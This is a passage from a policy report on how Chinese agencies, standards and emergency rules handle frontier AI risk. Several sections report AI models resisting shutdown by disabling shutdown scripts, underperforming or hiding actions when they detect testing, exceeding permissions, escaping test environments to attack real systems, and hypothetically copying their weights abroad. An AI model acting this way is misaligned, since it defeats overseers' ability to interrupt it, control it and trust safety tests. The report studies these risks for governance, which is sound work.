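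| Planning commission | He Lifeng | Used to run it; his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now | His posts are public, but his present influence is Sheehan's inference |
| Industry ministry | Zhang Guoqing | Oversees it as vice-premier | Sheehan |
| All State Council ministries | Li Qiang | Premier | Public |

The police report to China's top leaders through a separate body, the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission. Sheehan warns that charts of these reporting lines mix different kinds of authority. Some leaders control an agency only on paper, while others control one in practice without formal authority over it.

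The planning commission has the most connections. He Lifeng also runs the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs with Li Qiang as his deputy. Sheehan says he does not know how much influence these ties bring. But if the CAC proposed an expensive safety rule, the planning commission could at least take its objections to He or Ding, while the CAC took its case to Cai.

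It is unclear who would then decide. Cai and Ding both sit on the Politburo Standing Committee. Li Qiang outranks them, but the CAC is directly under the Central Committee and not an ordinary part of his government. No published procedure covers a serious dispute between the two agencies, but judging from the leaders' positions, it would probably have to go to the Standing Committee or to Xi.

### The planning commission's unannounced role

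The planning commission first became involved in AI through computing power. Its early projects included "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a scheme to build data centres in western China to serve the richer east, and it now works on a national computing network. It apparently took on its coordinating role when the leadership reconsidered, after ChatGPT's release, how tightly to control technology companies. Sheehan has heard that one of the commission's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group on AI policy, but he could not confirm this and does not know how effective the coordination is.

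The role is oddly informal for such an important job. Even the foreign ministry gives the head of its arms control department the title "coordinator for AI affairs", although he only coordinates work inside that ministry.

The public evidence fits Sheehan's account but does not prove it. The commission was listed second on the 2023 generative AI measures, though this may only reflect protocol, and it signed the AI ethics measures and the rules on AI companions in 2026. An economic planning agency has no obvious reason to regulate chatbots that act as romantic partners, so its signature suggests that it is responsible for AI policy in general. But other agencies may want its consent to any rule that affects an industry it is promoting.

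China's 2024 talks with the United States are weak evidence to the contrary. The Chinese readout listed the foreign ministry first, as head of the delegation, then the science ministry, the planning commission and the CAC. A coordinator of AI policy might be expected to rank above the science ministry. But the order may reflect diplomatic custom, and Sheehan thinks the planning commission would be a logical choice to lead a future delegation.

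### AI+, from slogan to plan

The planning commission publicly leads AI+. Until mid-2025, AI+ was what Singer and Sheehan call a "policy meme", a slogan that officials and companies used to raise support for AI projects but that didn't assign tasks to particular ministries. Provinces set their own targets. The target for Liaoning, an old industrial province in the northeast, was an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

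The State Council replaced the slogan with a plan addressed to every provincial government and ministry. It adopted the plan on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later, according to the notes to CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) reports that planning commission officials told reporters they would strengthen the commission's leadership role and overall coordination.

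Within days, the commission had issued a roadmap for carrying out the plan, with funding, reforms and steps against "disorderly competition", according to Zhu in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action Plan*. It also worked with the energy regulator to write the *Implementation Opinions* on "AI+" energy (2025), in which they promise new research platforms and training bases. This is familiar work for an economic planner. The State Council sets a goal, the commission explains how to reach it, and ministries and provinces fill in the details, hoping for funding.

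AI+ also gives the planning commission an interest in the CAC's filing system. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* notes that the State Council wants new AI legislation, a better system of security assessment and filing, and a flexible approach with different tiers of regulation. Because the plan aims to spread AI quickly, "better" more likely means faster approvals than more thorough tests. The tiers could be more useful for frontier risk, because they might let regulators treat the few developers of frontier models differently from the hundreds of companies filing ordinary chatbots. The current trigger for filing does not make that distinction.

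### Weighing new rules against growth

The planning commission's rise came with a new procedure, the "macro-policy orientation consistency evaluation". Before issuing a regulation, an agency has to assess how the regulation might affect the economy, particularly business confidence. Singer and Sheehan describe this as an attempt to make departments' policies fit together. Those policies can conflict, for example when one ministry is trying to revive investment while another frightens investors with a sudden crackdown.

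An evaluation would probably have helped critics of the CAC's first draft of its generative AI rules, since the draft's strictest demands might have delayed some products.

A rule on frontier models would be harder to evaluate fairly. Suppose the CAC proposed that developers test every large model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally. The companies could estimate the staff, computing time and months of delay involved. The CAC could not put a similar figure on the benefit, because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much the tests would reduce the chance of one. If the evaluators looked mainly at business confidence, the rule would seem burdensome and almost useless. They could avoid this by also considering what a serious accident would do to the economy, but the procedure Singer and Sheehan describe does not clearly require that.

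### Data moves towards the economic planners

In 2023 China also created the National Data Administration, under the planning commission. The new agency took over some of the CAC's work, including planning for "Digital China" (a programme for using digital technology in the economy and government), smart cities and information sharing between departments. The CAC remained responsible for data security and personal information.

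According to Sheehan, the change came because the CAC, which had led on data policy, focused on regulating data, while the leadership wanted an agency that would put data to use in the economy. The new agency's first head had worked at the CAC, and Sheehan thinks the appointment may have been a political compromise.

This part of the system changed again on 20 October 2026, when China National Data Group opened in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) says the state-owned company is meant to speed up the use of data and support the country's AI ambitions. According to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*, the National Data Administration will make policy, the company will handle commercial operations, and the agency that supervises central state-owned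 enterprises will oversee the company.

Developers may get better training data as a result. The new company matters for frontier risk mainly because it adds another central body with an interest in faster AI development. Someone will still have to decide whether certain datasets, such as detailed records of experiments on viruses, are too dangerous to share with every developer. The CAC is responsible for data security, but the new company will be under pressure to make data available.

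### Who would own a safety institute?

The clearest sign of competition over frontier safety came in 2024. In November 2023, Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A year later, the American government was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told the Chinese that they would need an institute of their own even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts worried about AI risks began pressing the government to create one.

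Several groups wanted the role of China's national AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute before any official one existed. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Sheehan was told that government agencies also competed for control of the national institute.

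The government chose none of the candidates. It supported a network of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, lists eight founding members:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
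- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry.

No body under the CAC is on the list. The last member, which coordinates industry associations, including the one for semiconductors, surprised Singer and colleagues most because it had little to do with AI. They suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or represent industry's interests.

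The government set up CnAISDA as a network, so it did not have to choose among the rival groups, but the network can do little by itself. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute started with 50 million pounds a year and over 100 full-time staff. Several CnAISDA members test models, including on whether they help users make dangerous chemicals, but they did so before the network existed. Membership does not give them a right to demand an unreleased model from a developer.

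CnAISDA's position in the government is also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who promoted the launch, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues thought this support might have come from the planning commission. In 2026 Sheehan wrote that he and others had been told CnAISDA was under the commission, although it was not formally part of the government. If so, the commission won the competition but gained mostly a group of outside experts.

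### A voice abroad

Some of those experts are very worried about frontier risk. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and China's only Turing Award winner, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and has written about the danger of permanently losing control of autonomous AI.

The initiative that CnAISDA presented in Paris reflects these concerns. It calls for international agreement on red lines and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. The English version also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten humanity. The Chinese version mentions early warning but not thresholds. Without thresholds, an early warning could be just a report, with no set point at which a developer must act.

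The name varies too. The English name usually puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. The organisers' English account of the Paris event, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), uses the Chinese order.

CnAISDA has mostly served as a point of contact for foreigners. Shortly before its launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as China's bid for a say in international AI safety discussions after the international network had started without China. That summer, CnAISDA's experts met foreign counterparts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described the CnAISDA group there as impressive but facing obstacles to real influence.

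On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed workshop at the same conference on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including delegation members from the United States, Britain, India and Singapore, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao described three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's ability to think. He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory described a way to rate the maturity of safety practices. The technical work came from CnAISDA's members, much as Singer and colleagues observed a year earlier.

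CnAISDA may now have a rival as China's representative abroad. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* reports that China used the conference to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body aimed especially at developing countries. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that this organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety, while the CAC kept control of regulation at home. That had not clearly happened by July, when CnAISDA still claimed to represent China in dealings with foreign safety institutes. The new organisation could take over much of the diplomacy, but as an international body it is poorly placed to inspect a Chinese developer's unreleased models.

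### Can a growth agency coordinate safety?

An economic planner is a sensible balance to the CAC because someone in government has to represent the economic costs of regulation, as the CAC's first draft of its generative AI rules showed. Singer and Sheehan see the planning commission's rise as a recognition that China could not sustain policies based purely on control. Most of that control concerned content, and relaxing it did not necessarily make frontier AI more dangerous, because a chatbot that may discuss more subjects is no more likely to escape from its developer.

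The planning commission could be a powerful ally for safety because it influences public funding and helps plan the national computing network. It could ask developers to test for dangerous capabilities in return for state support, which a small safety office would not have the bargaining power to do. This would not work on a company that paid for its own chips, but many Chinese developers would welcome help with computing power.

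The commission's stated priorities give little sign that it intends to do this. In July 2026 one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, set out its priorities for the AI industry up to 2030, when the current five-year plan ends. etnet's *【ＡＩ】發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026) lists them as innovation, wider use, links between different parts of the industry, international cooperation and, last, safety. The order proves little, because Chinese policy lists often put safety near the end. It is more revealing that the risks Wang named were data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information. He also wanted faster AI legislation and said that AI should remain under human control, but none of these risks involves a system escaping that control.

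Ten days later the commission published its *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan* (2026), which lists eight areas for work with other countries. The seventh, on safety, includes sharing information about cyber threats, cooperating in emergencies and preventing misuse. This comes closer to frontier risk, and an agreement to share threat information could help if criminals began using a new model to attack networks. But the plan does not specify which Chinese agency would collect the information or respond to it.

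The arrangement therefore seems better suited to correcting excessive content control than to dealing with frontier risk. The CAC brings long experience of policing content to negotiations over a rule, and the planning commission brings a plan to spread AI through the economy. Either could argue for testing frontier models before internal use, but neither is known to be responsible for doing so. CnAISDA gives Yao and Xue a better platform for making that argument to officials in both agencies, but they do not sign the rules.

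## Frontier risks in Chinese standards, law and emergency plans

Warnings like Yao and Xue's have been entering official documents since 2024, though the two may not sign the rules themselves. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum and adopted a decision on reform that promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese word for "safety" here, *anquan*, also means "security", so the phrase alone could refer to censorship as easily as to a model escaping human control. A broader meaning is more likely because the phrase appears in a passage on public safety, right after food and drugs, biosecurity and cybersecurity, while the management of generative AI appears in a separate passage on the internet and public opinion. The decision doesn't define the dangers or assign the work to any agency.

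In September 2024 Yao, Xue and the AI scientist Zhang Hongjiang joined foreign experts in asking governments to create institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", as Zhang and colleagues recount. In April 2025 Xi Jinping similarly told a Politburo study session that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". In a white paper on national security, the State Council then promised tiered management and rapid response for technologies such as AI. It is impossible to say how much the scientists contributed to these statements.

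### The framework of 2024 and its revision

TC260 published the first detailed official account of extreme risks, its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The committee presented it as technical guidance for a secure, reliable, fair and transparent AI ecosystem (China Daily, 2024). TC260 and CNCERT published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The government drafted it with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article from the science ministry's newspaper.

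The table compares the passages on frontier risk. The wording on loss of control follows the comparison in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might develop self-awareness, seek power and compete with humans for control | Adds that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence |
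| Self-replication | One of the steps by which future AI might gain power, along with obtaining outside resources | The same step, now after the leap |
| Weapons | AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Models absorb knowledge relevant to weapons during training, and people could lose control of that knowledge |
| Guiding principles | No separate principle on loss of control | Adds "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
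| Grading of risks | No grading system | Grades risks by application, level of intelligence and scale |

The change on weapons is more useful than it looks. Filtering a finished chatbot's output doesn't remove any dangerous knowledge the model picked up in training, and anyone with the weights can try to extract it. A regulator who took this seriously would want to examine the training data and the model before its release.

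The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. That is strong language for an internet regulator to publish, and it rules out reading *shikong* narrowly to mean a technology having messy social effects.

The new grading system could eventually help to separate frontier models from ordinary chatbots. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as one of the two main changes, along with the finer classification of risks. One of the three grading criteria is "level of intelligence", which the CAC's filing trigger does not include. But the other two, application and scale, give higher grades to products with many users. A very capable model that fifty engineers use inside the company that developed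 it might still get a low grade unless intelligence counted for more than the other criteria.

Neither version of the framework is binding, though policy databases can suggest otherwise. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* marks the first version as "enacted", and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* lists the second as a cybersecurity regulation.

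### Version 3.0 and models that deceive their testers

The government issued a third version of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260 again organised the work under the CAC's guidance. The most important change is that the framework now treats some loss of control as a present problem.

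TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now includes, among the ordinary defects of models, behaviour that departs from what the developer expected. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 gives three kinds of example from industry reports:

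- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation.
- Some models escaped from a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last example resembles the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, though TC260 names no company. Chinese models can do similar things. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

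TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, to interrupt it and to trust the results of safety tests. The filing system depends on those results. If a model can recognise a test, passing it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave afterwards, and the CAC's question banks were not designed to detect whether a model behaves differently when tested.

In a separate passage, TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task might form the intention to launch a cyberattack and carry it out by itself, in severe cases causing a widespread incident without warning. The CAC had publicly raised a similar danger two weeks earlier. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, one of its senior officials, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems outside, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping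 human control* (2026), a version of the Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

The preface goes further, saying that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, so its development could exceed what humans can foresee and control. TC260 also wants research on common international principles for "catastrophic risks". It admits that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot fix every copy, which is awkward for China because its leading companies publish their models' weights.

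The framework also covers many other problems, including biased training data, faulty sensors in robots, inaccurate personal information, and countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips. All of these fall under *anquan*, so an agency could truthfully claim to be working on the framework while concentrating on the easier problems.

The framework also has a diplomatic use. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, mentioned it the day after its release, when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings, and called for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". China gains from looking responsible at such a moment. But diplomacy doesn't explain why TC260 describes shutdown scripts and hidden abilities in so much detail. That detail suggests that some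 people involved in the drafting are following the technical research closely.

The framework's principles call for clear safety responsibilities for developers, service providers and users. They mention government supervision only in general terms and do not name an agency responsible for loss of control.

### From the framework to a standard

TC260 has to turn these warnings into standards before a company can test for them. In January 2025 it published a draft "AI Safety Standards System", which maps the existing and planned standards for putting the framework into practice. The detailed work falls to its AI safety working group, known as WG9. A recommended national standard normally goes through these steps:

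1. TC260 accepts a proposal and assigns it to a working group.
2. Research institutes and companies write a draft.
3. TC260 publishes the draft for comment and revises it.
4. The national standards authorities approve the final text and give it a "GB/T" number.
5. A regulator decides whether to rely on it, as the CAC does with the filing standard, GB/T 45654-2025.

A risk can be left out at any of these points. The clearest case is the filing standard, which has no test for self-replication or weapons, although the framework already covered both when the standard came out. The drafters may have omitted them because there was no agreed test, or because several of them worked for companies that would have had to pass one.

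Standards come closest to addressing frontier risk when they cover AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Standard. It calls for developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The document's title calls it "implementation opinions", a form that Chinese agencies use for policy rather than for rules with penalties, although news reports describe these points as requirements.

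A mandatory standard would be much stronger. Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may produce, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails one, and the State Council must approve the standard or authorise another body to do so. TC260's field already has one mandatory AI standard, which sets out how to label AI-made content. China has begun drafting another on the safety of agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. The drafting was still under way in September 2026, and no mandatory standard then in force dealt with loss of control or weapons.

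Much depends on what the drafters require. Rules on permissions, logs and human confirmation would prevent many everyday accidents, such as an agent deleting a company's files, but would do less about a model that deceives its testers. To address that, the standard would need to include tests that give the model both a reason and an opportunity to escape, and cover agents that a developer uses only internally. The ban on *producing* a product that fails the standard might reach those agents, although a company could argue that an internal tool isn't a product.

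### AI in China's emergency plans

Standards apply before an accident, and a separate body of Chinese law covers what happens afterwards. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring, response, and rebuilding. Officials have used this system for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics.

AI entered the system in February 2025, when the government released a new national emergency plan. The plan lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They may be right, but the list is weak evidence. The entry consists of two words, "AI" and *anquan* ("security"), and the most similar entry is data security, where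 a typical emergency is a leak. An official could comply by monitoring only for less severe risks, such as deepfakes that cause a panic.

TC260's guide to emergencies in generative AI services, issued in draft in December 2024 and finalised in September 2025, is more specific. It applies the four phases to a company that runs a service and recommends automatic monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs. It takes its ten categories of incident from the national standard on cybersecurity incidents. They include malware, network attacks, data incidents, forbidden content, equipment failure, abnormal behaviour and a category for everything else. AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with a model and hidden backdoors all count as incidents.

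The guide grades incidents as extremely serious, serious, relatively serious or ordinary, as China does for other emergencies. The national standard behind the categories bases the grade on the importance of the affected system, the damage to its operations and the harm to society. The guide's triggers for immediate reporting, such as repeated incidents or a large number of affected users, are also based on how far the damage has spread.

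The four-hour rule comes from the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which have applied since 1 November 2025. Unlike the guide, these measures bind companies. Operators of critical infrastructure have only one hour to report. Both deadlines apply to incidents graded "relatively serious" or higher. An incident can reach that grade if, for example, it causes direct losses of more than five million yuan or leaks the personal data of more than a million people. The measures define an incident as something that harms networks, information systems or the data and services on them, and negatively affects the state, society or the economy.

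Early in 2026 the system had to respond to an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Technology companies and local governments adopted it quickly, and central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government offices. CNCERT warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that someone could take over the agent, or that a misleading instruction could cause it to act without authorisation. The China AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association of companies, told organisations to monitor for abnormal behaviour and shut it down at once.

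The response was fast and the warnings were sensible. They came from bodies under two different ministries and from an industry group, which worked well enough because each could give useful advice without waiting for the others. But if an agent were still spreading, someone would have to decide which servers to switch off.

### Would a loss of control fit the grades?

The grades suit a loss of control that has already caused obvious damage, but they work badly in the period when stopping it would be easiest. The table applies the definition and thresholds in the CAC's reporting measures to four ways an agent at the Hangzhou company could misbehave.

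| Event | Harm that the grades count | Likely grade | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a test, the agent disables its shutdown script, and engineers cut the power | None | None | Probably none |
| The agent conceals its hacking ability from the company's testers | None | None | None |
| The agent copies the model's weights to a rented server abroad and does nothing else | Hard to measure, since no service has failed | None or ordinary, unless officials treat it as a threat to national security | Doubtful |
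| The agent breaks into a hospital network and shuts it down for a day | Interrupted services, financial loss, danger to patients | Relatively serious or higher | Yes for the hospital; less clear for the company |

A specialist would probably worry most about the copied weights. If the copy can keep running and obtain more computing power, the case meets this reference's definition of loss of control and is what TC260 has warned about since 2024. But because no system has failed and no user has complained, the company could honestly conclude that it had no reportable incident.

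Officials have some room to decide otherwise. The grades are based on harm to society and national security as well as financial loss, and the categories of abnormal behaviour and "other" incidents are broad enough to cover almost anything. Once the authorities knew about the copy, they could call it extremely serious and act on it. But they might not find out, because the company applies the thresholds first and has to report within four hours only if it decides the event has passed them.

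TC260's guide is also limited to providers of generative AI services, and an agent that the company's engineers use internally isn't a public service. The CAC's reporting measures don't have this limit because they apply to network operators, which include nearly every company with a computer network. But they cover damage to networks and data, not the capabilities a model has shown.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That is six times as long as the Chinese deadline, but the duty applies before anyone is hurt. The CAC could keep the shorter deadline and add a short list of events that a developer must report regardless of the damage: an escape from a test environment, an attempt to copy weights or a successful attempt to prevent a shutdown.

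Zhang and colleagues suggest other improvements to the four phases. Computing providers could monitor their clusters for signs of a model replicating itself, and developers could agree in advance to restrict even internal access to a model that proved too dangerous. Regulators and companies could also rehearse an emergency together. A rehearsal would be cheap and would probably show quickly whether the participants agreed about who could order a data centre to shut down.

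### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The highest-ranking text on AI risk is Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Its main paragraph is one sentence with five parts.

| Chinese text | Translation |
|---|---|
| 国家支持人工智能基础理论研究和算法等关键技术研发 | The state supports basic theoretical research on AI and the development of key technologies such as algorithms |
| 推进训练数据资源、算力等基础设施建设 | promotes the building of infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power |
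| 完善人工智能伦理规范 | improves ethical norms for AI |
| 加强风险监测评估和安全监管 | strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and *anquan* supervision |
| 促进人工智能应用和健康发展 | and promotes the use and healthy development of AI |

A second paragraph supports the use of AI and other new technologies to improve cybersecurity.

Only the fourth part matters for frontier risk. It puts the Third Plenum's promise into law, and a later regulation on dangerous models could cite it as its legal basis. Three of the other four parts are about building and using AI.

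The article names no agency, only "the state", which in a Chinese law can mean any ministry or all of them. The CAC can argue that the job falls to it because other parts of the law make it responsible for coordinating cybersecurity. That argument is reasonable for hacking and stolen model weights, but weaker for a biological weapon that someone designs with a chatbot's help, because this need not harm any network.

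The article also places no duties on companies. A developer therefore cannot violate it, or be fined under the law just for failing to monitor AI risks. Fines could still apply if the same failure broke another of the law's requirements, for example on network security.

A general AI law could fill these gaps. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research on broader legislation, according to The Straits Times. This research is an early stage of lawmaking, and Chinese officials have been discussing an AI law for years.

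### What companies have promised

Chinese companies have filled part of the gap with promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed safety commitments under the China AI Industry Alliance. DeepSeek signed about a month before it released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous abroad. The companies promised to assess a model's safety before releasing it and to keep testing it throughout its life, including with red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They also promised to manage security flaws and repair them promptly.

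The companies updated the commitments in July 2025 at a session CnAISDA convened at the World AI Conference, and five more companies joined. Under the new text, the companies should do more to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent it in high-risk settings. Zhang and colleagues cautiously read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

The promise to test models throughout their life is broader than anything in the filing rules, because it covers the months before release. But the commitments set no threshold at which a company must stop, and a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised earlier, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish frameworks that set limits on severe risks. They were among the eight of twenty signatories worldwide that had not done so by the time Zhang and colleagues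 wrote their paper.

Published test results are also scarce. Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. A company may have run tests without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did, and developers have good reasons to keep some details of a test on biological weapons secret. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing is being careful.

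### Frameworks and tests from Chinese laboratories

Research institutions have gone further than the companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, and version 2.0 followed in July 2026. Unlike TC260's framework, it connects particular test results to particular actions. The 2025 version works roughly like this:

1. Before training, the developer predicts what the model will be able to do from the results of smaller models.
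2. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.
3. If the model approaches a "yellow line", an early warning, the developer adds safeguards and oversight before continuing.
4. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or release.
5. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model.

One of the red lines in biology, for example, is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. The developer tests for this with question sets on dangerous knowledge and on laboratory work. These tests are imperfect because a model can answer many questions about viruses correctly without being much help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. But they measure the risk much more directly than a question bank on core socialist values does.

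The Shanghai framework could be the draft of a real frontier standard. It is Chinese, it covers the dangers that TC260 describes, and a state-backed laboratory helped write it. However, no one has the power to make companies follow it.

Some institutions test other organisations' models. In November 2025 CAICT, which already works for the industry ministry, reported on 15 publicly released models that write code, from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and rated two as high risk. One of its measures was how often people without training could get complete attack code out of a model, which comes close to what a regulator of frontier misuse would need to know.

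The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi leads, runs a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench. In the simulated operating systems and databases it includes, some models exceeded their permissions or did not stop when told to. China therefore has researchers who know how to test for the behaviour in TC260's framework. They choose which models to test, and usually have to wait until a developer makes one available.

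### The World Internet Conference study

Zeng also co-led work on the most recent large Chinese document on the subject, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The World Internet Conference published it in November 2026, and its contributors include Xue Lan, CAICT and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax.

The writing group compared how well 24 countries, including China and the United States, had prepared for frontier AI risks. It used public information up to 31 August 2026 and proceeded as follows:

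1. It divided preparedness into six areas, such as institutions, technical testing and emergency response.
2. It split the areas into 22 indicators, and those into 130 questions with a yes or no answer, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents.
3. It gave each country a grade from S (the best) to D on each of the 22 indicators, depending on which combination of questions got a yes.
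4. It counted S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

It did not add up the grades or rank the countries. The table shows, for some of the indicators, how many countries had relatively stable arrangements.

| Indicator | Countries out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and standards | 14 |
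| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Sharing risk information across borders and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling deployment and limiting permissions | 5 |
| Governing data, supply chains and open-source AI | 5 |

Governments have done best at producing documents. Only a quarter have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The Chinese grades also leave out the reporting of near misses, such as the escape attempts in the Hangzhou example.

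The method probably gives countries with content rules too much credit. Two of its questions are whether a country has an arrangement for assessing safety before deployment and whether it requires approval or filing for high-risk or frontier systems. China's filing system would seem to earn a yes to both, although none of its tests measures a dangerous capability. But the method is strict in excluding general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI, so the CAC's four-hour rule should not count as a duty to report AI incidents.

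The study takes catastrophic risk seriously but does not count it among today's most pressing problems, which it lists as crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems. It says that evidence about catastrophic risk is limited, coming mostly from capability tests and expert judgment, and that the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood. It still recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the means to shut a system down. It also advises caution in researching, developing and using superintelligence (AI at or above the best human level across most fields) until people can show that such systems are safe and controllable.

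The CAC organises the conference, but the writing group's disclaimer calls the conclusions scholarly assessments that "do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country". The group also warns against treating the results as a judgment on any country's ability to govern AI. The advice on superintelligence therefore does not commit any Chinese agency to anything, but it shows that Chinese experts and companies can put their names to a discussion of human extinction at an event run by the country's lead AI regulator.

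## The commerce ministry's frontier-model controls and the incident channel with the United States

China has drafted official thresholds for frontier models as part of its export controls. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Under the proposal, Announcement 48 of 2026, a company would need a licence to send the core technology of a leading AI model abroad.

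The commerce ministry has regularly added to this catalogue since 2001. In recent years it has mostly listed technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare-earth and battery-material processing, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. Of the 40 new entries, 14 are bans and 26 require a licence. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, counts 23 that concern AI. The table compares the proposed bans with the most similar licence requirements.

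| Subject | Export banned | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
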